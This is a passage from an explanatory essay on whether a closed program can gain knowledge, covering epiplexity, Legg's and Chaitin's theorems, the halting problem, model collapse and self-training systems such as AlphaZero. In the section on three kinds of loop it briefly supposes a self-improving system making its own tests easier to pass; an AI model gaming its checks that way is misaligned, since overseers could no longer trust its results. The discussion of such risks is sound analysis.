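*From Entropy to Epiplexity* acknowledges defects in the method. Both code lengths are only upper bounds, so their difference is not guaranteed to be a bound on anything, and a program of the estimated length might not run within the time limit. A network that learns slowly also gets a larger area than one that learns quickly and ends at the same loss. The researchers reduce this problem by choosing the network size, amount of training and other settings that give the shortest two-part code for a given computing budget.

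The second method, requential coding, trains a student network on text that a teacher network generates. At each step, it counts only the bits needed to specify the teacher's text to someone who already has the student. This gives an actual code with a known running time, but it takes two to ten times as long as the simpler method. The simpler method's estimates are typically several times larger, though the two methods usually rank data sets similarly. Epiplexity figures are therefore more useful for comparing data sets than as absolute amounts.

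### Automata, chess and hidden information

The first experiment used cellular automata, in which each cell in a row changes according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained language models on 100 million tokens of examples, each giving a random row of 64 cells and the same row 48 steps later. Rule 15 produces a periodic pattern, which the models learned almost immediately, so both measures were low. The models made no progress on rule 30, which gave high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Rule 54 produces complex but partly predictable patterns, and there the loss kept falling slowly and the epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally short and took the same computing time, so neither the length of a generating program nor its running time determines how much a learner can learn from its output.

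For the paradox about order, the researchers trained models on chess games from the website Lichess. One version of the data listed each game's moves and then its final position, and the other put the final position first. Inferring the moves from the final position is hard, whereas working out the position from the moves is routine. The position-first order gave higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, except at small computing budgets, where the two orders were about equal. After further training on new tasks, models from both orders solved chess puzzles equally well, but the position-first models were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

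The third paradox resembles a murder mystery, in which the author can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to reason from the clues. In the experiment, models were given a random row of 32 cells with the first few missing, and had to predict the row after four steps of rule 30. Producing this data only requires running the rule and deleting some cells, but the models learned to infer the missing cells from the parts of the answer they had already seen. The computation needed for this inference grew exponentially with the number of missing cells. The estimated epiplexity was higher than when no cells were missing.

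An easier version used sequences of eight symbols, with a table that gave the chances of each symbol following another. When part of the table was missing, models learned to use the entries they had and to estimate the others from the sequence so far, although the program that produced the sequences never estimates anything. Epiplexity was higher in this case than when the table was complete or entirely missing.

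Finzi and colleagues therefore suspect that the epiplexity of a program's output can exceed the program's length by more than any fixed amount. They haven't proved this, but they do prove that a deterministic program can greatly increase time-bounded entropy, since the generator turns 256 bits of it into nearly a billion. Time-bounded entropy measures apparent noise, however, and producing noise is not learning. So the proof refutes the slogan that computation can't create information for a limited observer, but the more interesting claim about structure depends on the experiments and a conjecture.

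Processing can't add much if a short and fast program can undo it, because an observer can run that program and apply the old model to the original data. Given the extra time to run it, the total of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy rises by at most the length of the undoing program plus a constant. So a program meant to make instructive data from what it already has should use steps that are hard to reverse, although rule 30 and the generator show that this isn't enough to make the data instructive.

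### Does more epiplexity mean better data?

The researchers hope that epiplexity will help people choose training data, because a model that has learned more structure may reuse it on new tasks. In their measurements, epiplexity was highest for ordinary web text, lower for chess games and lowest for small images. More than 99 percent of the information in the images was unpredictable detail. This ranking fits the observation that models trained on text transfer to other tasks more widely than models trained on images, but three kinds of data are too few to establish a general rule.

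In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) call the hypothesis "largely untested", although their group includes two of the original researchers. They trained separate models with 124 million weights on each of five sources, including scientific papers, computer code and Wikipedia. Sources with higher epiplexity tended to give better average results on seven other tasks (correlation 0.88). But with only five sources, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

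They then built a method that keeps choosing the data with the greatest predicted gain in epiplexity. The table gives average accuracy on ten tasks, in percent. Adaptive Data Optimization (ADO) is an earlier method that favours data on which the loss is falling fastest.

| Model size | No selection | ADO | Selection by epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million weights | 38.7 | 39.4 | 39.5 |
| 1.3 billion weights | 42.2 | 42.8 | 43.3 |

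For the smaller model, the advantage over ADO is within the variation between training runs. For the larger model, it exceeds that variation but is still only half a percentage point.

*PRECOCIAL* (2026) also measures the epiplexity of data from various synthetic programs and compares it with how well a model predicts Wikipedia text after training on that data. Higher epiplexity went with lower prediction error (a rank correlation of −0.64), while the data's remaining unpredictability had no clear relationship with that error (−0.08). But epiplexity distinguished broad types of program better than similar programs within one search. In two of three searches, data from a fifth-round program had higher epiplexity than data from the final program, although the final program's data led to better predictions.

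*Compositional Objectives* (2026) objects that direct training would require a signal that takes little computation for each batch of data, and that neither estimation method naturally gives one. Su and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting curves to the loss and predicting the gain from them, which makes the method usable but adds another approximation.

### Half of a list with 1,024 positions

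Zenil and colleagues use a simple search to illustrate how more computing can help without new data. A list of 1,024 positions has a 1 at one randomly chosen position and zeros everywhere else. The list determines where the 1 is, so it carries log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information about the position.

Suppose a learner has time to inspect only the first 512 positions. Half the time, it finds the 1 and gains all 10 bits. The other half, it finds only zeros, which leaves 512 possibilities and gains one bit. The average is 5.5 bits. In general, inspecting b of n positions gives

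log n − ((n − b)/n) log(n − b)

bits, which here is 10 − 0.5 × 9 = 5.5. Looking at a single position gives only about 0.01 bits, and looking at 1,023 gives all 10, because the last position follows by elimination. The list never changes.

In their general definition, accessible information is the most mutual information that the output of any procedure available within a budget b can have with the unknown mechanism M, with the background knowledge and data held fixed. If a larger budget permits every procedure that a smaller one did, accessible information cannot fall as the budget grows. It also cannot exceed the mutual information between M and the complete data and background knowledge. The non-growth theorems set this upper bound, and a learner with a limited budget gets closer to it by computing.

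Zenil and colleagues restrict a procedure's outputs to the kind of prediction, description or decision under study, which whoever applies the definition has to specify. Without this restriction, a procedure that simply copied the data would reach the maximum immediately, and a copy of an encrypted file would count as fully accessible. They don't offer the definition as a new universal measure, and it couldn't serve as one without such choices. The search example also leaves open whether inspecting a position is computing or observing. It is computing for a closed program with the whole list in memory, but observing for a scientist opening 512 boxes, because every look brings in new data.

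### Knowledge or only learnability?

All three measures exclude most of the noise that made K an absurd measure of knowledge, and all can change through computing alone. These properties do not establish that they measure knowledge.

Like sophistication, epiplexity has the same value whether or not anyone has studied the data. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) calls it a static, in-principle quantity that concerns the available structure rather than the process of learning it. Usable information is likewise calculated with the best rule in the family, even if the observer is using a worse one. Knowledge requires that someone has learned something, but these measures describe only what someone could learn, so they also miss what Kepler learned from Brahe's tables.

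*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) partly fills this gap by defining a second kind of epiplexity as the mutual information between an agent's internal state and the hidden structure of its environment. This quantity belongs to an agent and concerns a particular world, but it brings back the earlier problem that mutual information barely distinguishes truth from falsehood.

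The other measures can also give credit for falsehoods. A learner could extract nearly as much structure from an encyclopaedia with "It is false that" in front of every sentence as from the accurate original. A procedure that finds the 1 in Zenil's list and always reports the next position (or the first, if the 1 is in the last) gets the full 10 bits, though every answer is wrong. Usable information does better when Y is a fact about the world, because it scores predictions against what actually happens. But if Y is a record of what a liar said, good predictions of Y can consist entirely of falsehoods.

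They also depend on the observer in a way that knowledge usually doesn't. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) describes a simulator of market crises. A learner that sees only the simulated prices may have to work out how falling prices force investors to sell, which lowers prices further. For a learner that also has the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the same prices can be far lower. This is reasonable if epiplexity measures what remains to be learned, but if it measured knowledge, the person with the code would know less.

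More time can have the same effect. When Finzi and colleagues trained models to predict rule 54 many steps ahead, those with little computing power had to learn shortcuts, such as recognising groups of cells that travel together and predicting their collisions. Epiplexity rose with the computing budget up to a point, then dropped sharply when models that worked through the steps one at a time became the better choice, probably because they had found the short rule itself. An observer that can run the rule does not need the shortcuts, but it would be odd to conclude that it knows less about the automaton. The researchers expect such drops to be uncommon with natural data at realistic budgets.

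Structure also doesn't have to be useful. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* states that higher epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task, because a model may learn a lot that is irrelevant to that task. A learner could, for example, spend years learning the rules of an invented game that nobody plays. Epiplexity could still measure knowledge, since people can know useless things, but this is a reason not to use it alone as a measure of ability.

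The time limit clearly improves the definition of knowledge for mathematics. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, a blog post about the paper, considers all theorems that Lean, a proof checker, accepts within a finite time. A short program can list them by generating every string and keeping those that pass, so they have almost no structure under the classical theory. A learner with limited time would probably do better with a longer program that stores ideas that many proofs reuse. Those stored ideas are much closer to what a mathematician knows, although nobody has measured this.

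### Which version of the claim is false

None of this conflicts with non-growth, because the theorems limit different quantities. The sum of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy is at least the Shannon entropy and at most the string's length, up to a constant. For the generator's output, the lower bound is at most 256 bits and the upper bound is about a billion. An observer with unlimited time can reduce the sum to a few hundred bits by searching for the seed, but for a fast observer it stays near a billion. Running the generator therefore makes the data much harder to describe for a fast observer without the seed, but it adds almost nothing to K, and a program that has the seed can predict every bit.

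The claim that a closed program cannot increase its knowledge fails if knowledge means what a user with a fixed computing budget can get out of the program's memory. The two coin flips are a counterexample for a very limited user, and the number N is one for a realistic user if factoring is as hard as people believe. Before the search, a user with one second of computing time can extract almost nothing about the smaller factor beyond its approximate size and a few simple exclusions. Afterwards, the same user can read off all 1,024 of its binary digits. The program received no input, and K of its memory rose by at most a constant.

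A closed program can benefit in the same way by using its own output. It can run an automaton from thousands of starting rows, train a small predictor on the results, and then answer new questions about the automaton in a fraction of the time a full simulation would take. If knowledge requires being able to produce the answer in a reasonable time, the program has gained one thing it requires. The program still needs a reason to trust its predictor, which it can get by simulating some new cases in full and comparing the results. It has no such method for a coin that someone flipped and hid, and its accessible information about that coin is zero at every computing budget.

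## Does a more capable program have to contain more information?

Several theorems connect what a program can do with how long it must be. They matter because the argument against self-improving AI depends on the premise that greater ability requires more information. If that were true of every ability, a closed program could improve only as fast as its complexity grows, and its complexity hardly grows at all.

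### Predicting every simple sequence

The theorem closest to ordinary ideas of intelligence comes from *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2018), which first appeared in 2006. Legg defines a predictor as a program that reads the beginning of an endless sequence of bits and always gives a guess about the next one. It learns to predict the sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes, so that every guess is right from some point on. Nobody has to know when that point has come, and the predictor can use as much time, memory and data as it needs.

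The complexity of an endless sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it bit by bit forever. Legg showed that the shortest predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits is about n bits long.

The proof adds a count of bits to Putnam's argument, in which a second program defeats a predictor p by always outputting the opposite of its guess. The second program consists of p and a short fixed routine, so its output has complexity at most K(p) + c. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this output must have complexity above n, so K(p) must exceed n − c. For example, if the routine takes 100 bits, a 5,000-bit predictor gets every bit wrong on some sequence of complexity at most 5,100. Making random guesses doesn't help the predictor much, because the second program can estimate which guess is less likely and output that bit.

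A predictor slightly longer than n bits can learn to predict any endless sequence printed by a program of up to n bits. The predictor contains h, the number of such programs that print endless sequences. After seeing k bits of a sequence, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It then picks one whose first k bits of output match the bits seen so far and predicts that program's next bit. Once k is large enough, only the h endless programs print k + 1 bits, and from some point on the predictor is always right. For n = 1000, stating h takes about 1,021 bits.

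In this case, extra information does make a program more capable, but only if it is the right information. No program can calculate h for every n.

### A gigabyte of noise, repeated forever

The theorem concerns predictors that can learn all sequences up to some complexity, but a predictor can be much simpler than a particular sequence it learns. Suppose a gigabyte of coin flips repeats forever. This sequence has a complexity of about eight billion bits, but a short program can learn it by predicting from the shortest repeating block that fits the data so far. The program predicts about half of the bits in the first gigabyte wrong and almost none after that.

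The program now has to remember the gigabyte, so program and memory together are as complex as the sequence. But the gigabyte came in as data, and Legg's theorem applies only to what the predictor contained before it saw any data. The theorem therefore constrains what a designer has to build in, but not what a system with access to data can learn.

Legg also proves that for every n, there is an individual sequence that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn, although the sequence's own complexity is only slightly more than n. However, such sequences are practically impossible to compute. One fixed, short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program reaches the kth bit in fewer than 2<sup>k</sup> steps, for all k from some point on. After seeing k bits, this predictor runs all programs of up to k bits for 2<sup>k+1</sup> steps each, then predicts the next bit using the first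 program, in a fixed order, that matches the data.

So if a sequence needs a long predictor, any program that prints it takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> steps to reach the nth bit for infinitely many n. The very fast computer in the earlier examples takes about 2<sup>118</sup> steps in ten billion years, so it could not reach the first such bit after the 118th in that time.

Legg proves a further limit, modeled on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For any consistent formal system, there is a number m such that, for every n above m, no proof in the system can show that a particular predictor learns all sequences up to complexity n. He estimates that m is on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of system and machine. He concludes that mathematics can't discover very powerful predictors and that developing them must at some point become mainly experimental. But experiments can't prove that a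 predictor is this powerful either, because no finite number of correct guesses shows that it has made its last mistake. Someone could still build one by luck, or build a predictor that does well on the sequences people care about, without a proof that it works.

### What a theory cannot prove about complexity

Legg's last proof follows one by Gregory Chaitin about formal theories. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of proof precise enough for a program to list all the theorems. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) defines the theory's complexity as the length of the shortest program that lists them. Chaitin proved that every such theory whose theorems are true has a bound k, roughly equal to its complexity. Nobody can use the theory to prove "K(x) is greater than k" for any string x, even though the statement is true for all but finitely many strings.

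The proof resembles the one that no program can calculate K. Suppose a 10,000-bit program lists the theorems of some theory, and a 1,000-bit routine searches them for one of the form "K(x) is greater than 12,000" and prints x when it finds one. Stating the number 12,000 takes about 21 bits, so the whole program is about 11,021 bits long. If it found such a theorem, it would print a string that no program that short can print, so the theory contains no such theorem. Yet nearly every string of a million bits has a complexity above 12,000.

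Chaitin worked out the additive constant for his own version of the programming language LISP. He reports in *The Limits of Mathematics* that a theory of N bits can't be used to prove that any particular object has a complexity greater than N + 2,359 bits. It also can't determine more than N + 7,581 bits of the halting probability, which is the chance that the universal machine stops if it reads coin flips as its program. *Leibniz, Information, Math and Physics* concludes from such results that David Hilbert was badly mistaken to think that one fixed theory could cover all of mathematics.

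### Does the bound measure a theory's power?

Chaitin drew the stronger conclusion that the complexity of a theory's axioms measures the theory's power. He compared complexity to weight, and said that ten pounds of axioms could never yield a twenty-pound theorem. If he were right, proving more would require starting with more information, and a closed program could never become a better mathematician.

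Michiel van Lambalgen criticised this reading in 1989, and Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, argues that it is false. One of his objections is that Chaitin confuses the complexity of a theorem with the complexity it asserts. The axiom "everything is identical to itself" is very short, but "w = w" follows from it for every w, including a million-bit record of coin flips, so a short axiom can yield an arbitrarily complex theorem. Chaitin's theorem limits only how complex a string can be proved to be.

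More complex axioms can be weaker. A long list of equations of the form n = n, for numbers chosen at random, is very complex but proves less than the single axiom that every number equals itself. Among theories in use, the standard set theory ZFC appears to have simpler axioms than primitive recursive arithmetic, although it is far stronger.

The exact limit on what a theory can prove about complexity also has little to do with its strength. It depends on the smallest program that never halts but that the theory can't prove never halts. As long as the theory can't rule out that this program will eventually print x, it can't prove that x has no program that small. Adding the true statement that this program never halts is enough to raise the limit. Raatikainen adds a finite number of such statements to a very weak theory of arithmetic until its limit exceeds that of second-order arithmetic,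 which can prove all of ordinary mathematics. The extended theory still proves hardly any mathematics. Van Lambalgen had already pointed to an infinite series of theories of different strengths that all have the same limit.

Raatikainen's more striking examples are less convincing. He numbers programs in an artificial way to make the limit zero for any chosen theory, or to make it far exceed the complexity of the theory's axioms. These results are consistent with Chaitin's inequality, because its additive constant depends on the machine and can be enormous if the machine is odd enough. But they do show that we may learn little about a particular theory from the inequality.

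None of this refutes the theorem itself, as Raatikainen acknowledges. To prove that some string has a complexity above n, a theory must have a complexity of at least about n. But having more bits does not imply having more power, or vice versa. *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (Porter, 2021) examines a new strategy for defending Chaitin's claims that is based on later refinements of the theorem.

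### Deciding which programs halt

*Complexity and Intelligence* uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop, to discuss the same mistaken inference. No program can solve the halting problem for all programs, but one can solve it for programs up to a certain size.

Suppose a program s correctly determines whether any program of up to n bits halts. Now build a program q that runs s on q's own code, then runs forever if s answers that q halts and stops if s answers that it doesn't. Then s can't be right about q, so q must be longer than n bits. But q consists only of s and a short fixed routine, so s must have at least n − c bits, where c is a constant that depends on the length of the routine.

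About n bits are also enough to decide which programs of up to n bits halt. Of those that halt, one runs longest. A solver with this program built in can run it alongside any other program of up to n bits. If the other program hasn't stopped by the time the built-in one does, it never will.

The argument against self-improvement is that solving the halting problem for programs up to size n takes about n bits, so a system has to gain bits to solve more of it, and a closed system can't. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the step from the theorem to "increasing your complexity increases what you can solve" a non sequitur, because the bound is only a necessary condition and extra bits need not help if they are random. He is right, but the bits are still necessary, so no closed program can solve the halting problem for programs much longer than itself.

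A 500-state Turing machine can solve the halting problem for all machines of up to 50 states, because the longest-running 50-state machine and the necessary simulator fit in fewer than 500 states. Yudkowsky therefore goes too far in the other direction when he writes that he would "drop dead of shock" if one did. He is right, though, that almost no 500-state machine comes close. Nobody could identify the working machine by reasoning alone, because they would have to prove that its built-in 50-state machine runs longest.

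The bound also depends on requiring a final answer. Legg's standard of learning only requires answers to be right from some point on. A very short program can meet that standard for the halting problem, for programs of every size. It first answers "never halts" for each program it is given, then runs that program and changes the answer if it halts. Each answer changes at most once and is eventually right, but the user can't tell whether a "never halts" is final.

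### A civilisation from 400 bits

To show how much ability may fit into a short program, *Complexity and Intelligence* describes a hypothetical 400-bit program that simulates an immense universe. Intelligent life evolves there and, after an enormous time, forms a civilisation that spans galaxies. The program then sends this civilisation a mathematical problem, explains how to reply and threatens to destroy its universe if the answer is wrong. However much the civilisation has learned, the whole simulation has a complexity of only 400 bits. That is far less than the complexity of the human who wrote the program, although the civilisation is far better at mathematics.

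The figure of 400 bits is a guess, and nobody has such a program. The argument only requires that simple rules could lead to capable minds, which is plausible if the laws of our universe are simple. The program must also get an answer out of the simulation. A single mind in a huge universe can be much more complex than the whole universe, because its description must include its location. A program that had to locate a particular mathematician could therefore be very long. Yudkowsky's story avoids this by having the civilisation find the message and reply in a fixed format.

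The ceiling still applies to the civilisation. It can't give the right answer about some programs of little more than 400 bits, however long it thinks.

The figure of 400 bits applies only to the complete history of the simulation. Its state at one moment can be more complex, by up to roughly the logarithm of the running time. That logarithm is small for any real computer but gigantic for the running times Yudkowsky imagines, so his statement that closed systems never gain complexity is badly wrong for his own example. This doesn't help the argument against self-improvement, because the extra bits may only specify the time.

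### Can observation supply the missing mathematics?

Yudkowsky doubts that sensory input would raise any ceiling that closed systems face in mathematics. A closed system with unlimited memory could write out every possible sensory experience up to some length, along with its own reaction to each. If reading a certain proof in a book would convince it of a theorem, it could find the proof this way without the book.

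Yudkowsky argues that if a light in the sky flashed the answers to halting problems, an observer would have no way of knowing that they were right, so the observer's designer would have to make it trust the light in advance. He adds that no light in a computable universe would give the right answers. Levin's Independence Postulate leads to a similar conclusion about our own universe.

The first reply is too quick, because an observer could test the light. When it signals that a program halts, the observer can run the program and wait. The observer can also ask it about programs that search for proofs, then check any proofs they find. After thousands of successes, trusting the light might be as reasonable as trusting a telescope. But this would be evidence from experience, and no finite number of tests could establish that the light was right about a program that never halts.

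The argument also assumes unlimited computing time. Someone given the 2,048-bit number N could in principle factor it without observing anything else, but this would take far longer than a lifetime by any method now known. If they saw the factors written down, they could confirm them with one multiplication. Observation can therefore give any real reasoner mathematical results that are easy to check but infeasible to find. Yudkowsky's claim holds for what a closed system could eventually work out, but doesn't address how much it could work out this century.

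### A string that no simpler program can choose

Another argument, discussed on LessWrong, starts by supposing that a string S is the source code of an intelligence better than every simpler one. A closed program much shorter than K(S) can't produce S as its chosen output. It could print all strings in turn, including S, but it couldn't pick S out. The program therefore can't build this intelligence, however often it rewrites itself.

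The reasoning is valid, apart from the small allowance for running time, so the conclusion depends on S. There may be no such string beyond a certain length, because a general method of thinking might fit in a moderate number of bits, with further progress coming from more hardware, time and data. This can't be literally true if "better" means solving at least one more problem, because by Legg's theorem every predictor fails on some sequence that another predictor learns.

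But being "better than every simpler one" is a much stronger condition than solving one more problem. Legg's predictor with h built in learns every sequence of complexity up to 1,000, which no much shorter predictor can do. Yet it fails on a sequence that repeats the same gigabyte of noise, because it finds no matching program, while the simple predictor that looks for repeating blocks succeeds. Neither is better at everything, and a combination of the two will still fail on some other sequences. To rank all programs, one has to decide how much each kind of problem counts.

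If S exists, an open system might get the missing bits from its observations, which can contain far more bits than its original code. Whether it can then produce S depends on what it observes.

The argument would have support if S existed and a closed program couldn't reach it. Brute-force search offers a good reply. A short program can go through all possible programs in order, give each a fixed amount of time to answer some hard questions, and print the one with the best score. If the search routine, the questions, the time limit and the stopping point take 10,000 bits in total, the winner has a complexity of at most 10,000 bits plus a constant, however long its code is. So if a short test can single out S, then S isn't complex. S can be out of reach only if every test that singles it out is nearly as complex as S itself.

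A short test seems possible for many abilities. It could consist of problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, like those Mahoney suggested, or of predicting what randomly generated programs will print. For other qualities, the test may have to be long. Testing whether a powerful system would do what people want takes a lot of information about what they want, or a reliable way of getting it from them. A closed program that started without that information couldn't generate it.

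The search also shows that a bound on complexity has little to do with feasibility. There are about 2<sup>1,001</sup> programs of up to 1,000 bits, but in ten billion years the fast computer could run only one step of each program of up to about 117 bits. Brute force proves that the theorems allow a short program to find a much better one, but doing so in practice requires a far more selective search.

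### How far away the ceiling is

For certain kinds of problems, no program can handle every instance up to a size much greater than the program's own length. Real systems are probably far below this limit.

Goldbach's conjecture illustrates how little information a very capable program might need. It states that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved or refuted it. A program of perhaps a thousand bits can check the even numbers in turn and halt if it finds an exception. A halting solver, which determines whether any program of that length halts, could therefore settle the conjecture and many others. The solver would need only slightly more than a thousand bits. A language model with seven billion weights takes up about a hundred million times as many bits and can't do what the solver does. Yudkowsky guesses that even people in a future civilisation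 with infinite space and time would never agree on the longest running time of a halting machine with 100 states.

The ceiling also does little to limit speed. Legg's short predictor for sequences that take fewer than 2<sup>n</sup> steps would get through fewer than 60 bits on the fast computer in ten billion years. A predictor of the same length that got through those bits in an hour would be a vast improvement. Legg's proof also works for measures of complexity that include computing time, as long as reversing a bit takes little computation. A predictor that learns every sequence up to a given complexity, measured this way, must therefore be about as complex itself. But this limit again applies only to learning every such sequence, and it still allows large gains in speed on the sequences that a system actually meets.

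The shortest program that can do a single task may be very short. Given enough time, a program of modest length can play perfect chess by following every possible game to its end. Better chess programs have to find good moves sooner, but they don't have to contain more information than that one. The shortest program is long only for tasks that depend on many particular facts, like those in a telephone directory.

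## What do AI systems that learn from their own output show?

The theorems allow a closed program to become far more capable, but they don't show that any real system does so. Many AI systems now learn partly from text, games or code they produce themselves. Nobody can calculate K for such a system, so we can't use these systems to test the theorems. We can still use them to see how much a system gains by computing, as long as we separate what it computed from what it received.

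Some external checks bring new information about the world into an AI system, while others only make the system compute more. A proof checker is external to a language model because the model's confidence has no influence on the verdict. But the model and the checker could run on one computer with no network connection, using a pseudorandom generator in place of coin flips, and together they would be a closed program. A thermometer can't be made part of a closed program in this way, because its readings depend on the weather.

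### A model that copies itself

Suppose a language model Q writes a great deal of text, and a successor R trains only to predict that text. R's average loss, over texts X drawn from Q, is

E[−log R(X)] = H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

H(Q) is the Shannon entropy of Q's text, which R can't change. D(Q‖R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits it takes to encode Q's text with R's probabilities instead of Q's own. It is never negative and is zero only when R equals Q, so the best successor is an exact copy of Q. Zenil and colleagues conclude that a model that only imitates itself has no direction in which to improve.

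For example, suppose a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, but a model assigns heads a probability of 90 percent and generates flips at that rate. On these flips, a successor that also assigns 90 percent has a loss of 0.469 bits per flip, while one that assigns the correct 70 percent has a loss of 0.637. Training on this data therefore moves the successor's estimate away from 70 percent.

That result assumes an unlimited supply of text. With finite samples the successor also loses diversity. Take a very simple learner that draws N items from its predecessor and adopts their frequencies as its own probabilities. Let V be the chance that two independent draws from a model differ, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. Two draws from the successor land on the same item in the sample with a probability of 1/N, and then they must agree. Otherwise they land on two separate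 items, which the predecessor drew independently and which therefore differ with a probability of V. The successor's average diversity is

(1 − 1/N) V.

With samples of 1,000 items, half the diversity is gone after about 693 generations. Rare items can disappear much sooner. An item that makes up one in a thousand of the predecessor's output has a 37 percent chance of being absent from such a sample, and once absent it never comes back. A neural network can assign some probability to items it hasn't seen, so it won't follow this formula exactly, and Zenil and colleagues don't claim that it does.

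The self-imitation result also doesn't rule out every kind of improvement. R may be a smaller network that makes the same predictions in a tenth of the time, which its users would consider an improvement. A model can also train on a selection from its output. Suppose it answers each yes-or-no question of a certain kind correctly 60 percent of the time. The majority among 101 answers to such a question is right about 98 percent of the time, so a successor trained on the majority answers will do much better, without any outside information. But where the model is right only 40 percent of the time, the same training makes the successor wrong about 98 percent of the time. The majority vote adds a new objective that rewards consistency, and it helps only where the model is already right more than half the time.

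### Mixing in outside data

Zenil and colleagues represent outside data with a simple mixture. P is the true distribution, Q<sub>t</sub> is the model at generation t, and α<sub>t</sub> is the weight of outside data in the next update:

Q<sub>t+1</sub> = α<sub>t</sub>P + (1 − α<sub>t</sub>)Q<sub>t</sub>.

Subtracting P from both sides shows that each update multiplies the model's error by 1 − α<sub>t</sub>. The share of the original error that remains after t generations is the product of these factors. The table gives that share for three ways of choosing α<sub>t</sub>, with t starting at 0.

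| Weight of outside data | Error left after 10 generations | After 100 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 10 percent | 35% | 0.003% | none |
| 1/(t + 2) | 9% | 1% | none |
| 1/(t + 2)² | 55% | 50.5% | 50% |

So the outside share can shrink towards zero and still correct the model completely, as long as the sum of the shares grows without limit. In the last row the shares add up to only about 0.64, and half the error remains permanently. When the samples are finite, their size must also grow fast enough for the correction to outweigh the sampling noise.

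### Model collapse

Researchers saw this kind of decline in neural networks before they had much theory for it. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) cites two early studies, by Ilia Shumailov's and Sina Alemohammad's groups, in which generative models trained repeatedly on their own output became worse and less varied. Shumailov's group trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each successor on text generated by the previous model. In their best-known example, the ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits.

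Later work has mostly studied when collapse happens. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, but that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable in a model of bell-shaped distributions where each generation's output entirely replaces the earlier data, and adds that keeping even 1 percent of real data changes the result.

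This seems to conflict with a result on "strong" model collapse, described in *Context Collapse* (2026), in which as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving. But the two results use different standards. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes that definitions vary, and counts a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than it would with the same amount of natural data. A model can meet that definition without getting worse from one generation to the next.

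Suppose we estimate a coin's bias from data in which one flip in a thousand comes from a faulty model that is off by 10 percentage points. The estimate then has a permanent error of 0.01 points. With a million flips, this error is hard to notice because the chance error is about 0.05 points. With ten billion flips, the chance error falls to about 0.0005 points, and the permanent error is 20 times as large. The estimate is still accurate to about 0.01 points, but collecting more data no longer improves it noticeably.

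Checking the synthetic data is another way to avoid model collapse. *Beyond Model Collapse* argues in its subtitle that scaling up with synthetic data requires verification. A later paper, *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), distinguishes the near-term gains from the long-run outcome. If the verifier makes errors, we should expect the model to drift towards them.

Model collapse is weak evidence that a closed program can't gain knowledge, though some people take it as confirmation. The non-growth theorems show that such a program's information about the world can't substantially rise. In model collapse that information falls, because the original data is thrown away. A closed program that kept its first training set could go back to it. The later generations also didn't produce the information they lose, since the first model got it from text that people wrote.

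### Three kinds of loop

Zenil and colleagues distinguish three ways a system can learn from its own output. In a closed distributional loop, a model generates examples and its successor trains mainly to match them. In an externally evaluated loop, the model may still generate nearly everything, but rules, measurements or a checker determine what counts as success. In a mechanism-seeking loop, the system proposes an explicit hypothesis, derives consequences that were not already in its data and tests them. For example, an astronomer might work out a law of motion from past positions and then use it to predict the next eclipse.

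These systems also show that autonomy is different from isolation. A laboratory robot that runs its own experiments may need no people, but its errors can still show up in its measurements. A model that writes and grades its own examples can be isolated even while people watch every step, because its grades aren't checked against anything outside it.

Their account is most persuasive about the value of testing a system's output independently. It is less clear how much a system can improve with a fixed test. The rules of chess never need improving, but a system meant to become better at everything would eventually have to improve its own tests, and something would then have to stop it from making them easier to pass. Zenil and colleagues regard this as the hard part of recursive self-improvement, and none of the systems below has had to solve it.

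### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is still the clearest case of a program improving by computing. Its designers gave it the rules, a search method and a neural network with random weights, but no human games to learn from. It played against itself, and after each batch of games it adjusted the network to predict the winner and the moves its search had preferred. After nine hours of training at chess on thousands of specialised chips, it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, winning 155 and losing 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish.

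A program that generates the legal moves in chess and recognises the end of a game fits in a few thousand characters, or tens of thousands of bits. The main part of AlphaZero's network has 38 layers with 256 × 256 × 9 weights each, a total of about 22 million weights. At 32 bits per weight, they take up over 700 million bits.

By the measure of K, almost none of this is new, as long as a short formula supplies the random numbers and the chips keep strictly in step. Even if the training software took ten million bits, more than 98 percent of the bits in the weights would be redundant. (The actual run drew random numbers, so its weights may contain some real noise, but nobody thinks the noise is what beat Stockfish.)

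Training improved AlphaZero's play within a time limit. It produced a network that recognises good moves in a fraction of a second, instead of relying on an exhaustive search that nobody could finish. Everything AlphaZero learned about chess follows from the rules, which were in the program from the start. AlphaZero is therefore a direct counterexample to the claim that a closed program can't gain ability, but it doesn't show whether such a program could learn about anything outside the game.

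### AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, applies a similar loop to computer programs. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores it. Language models propose changes, the scoring program runs each new version, and the best versions go into the prompts for the next round.

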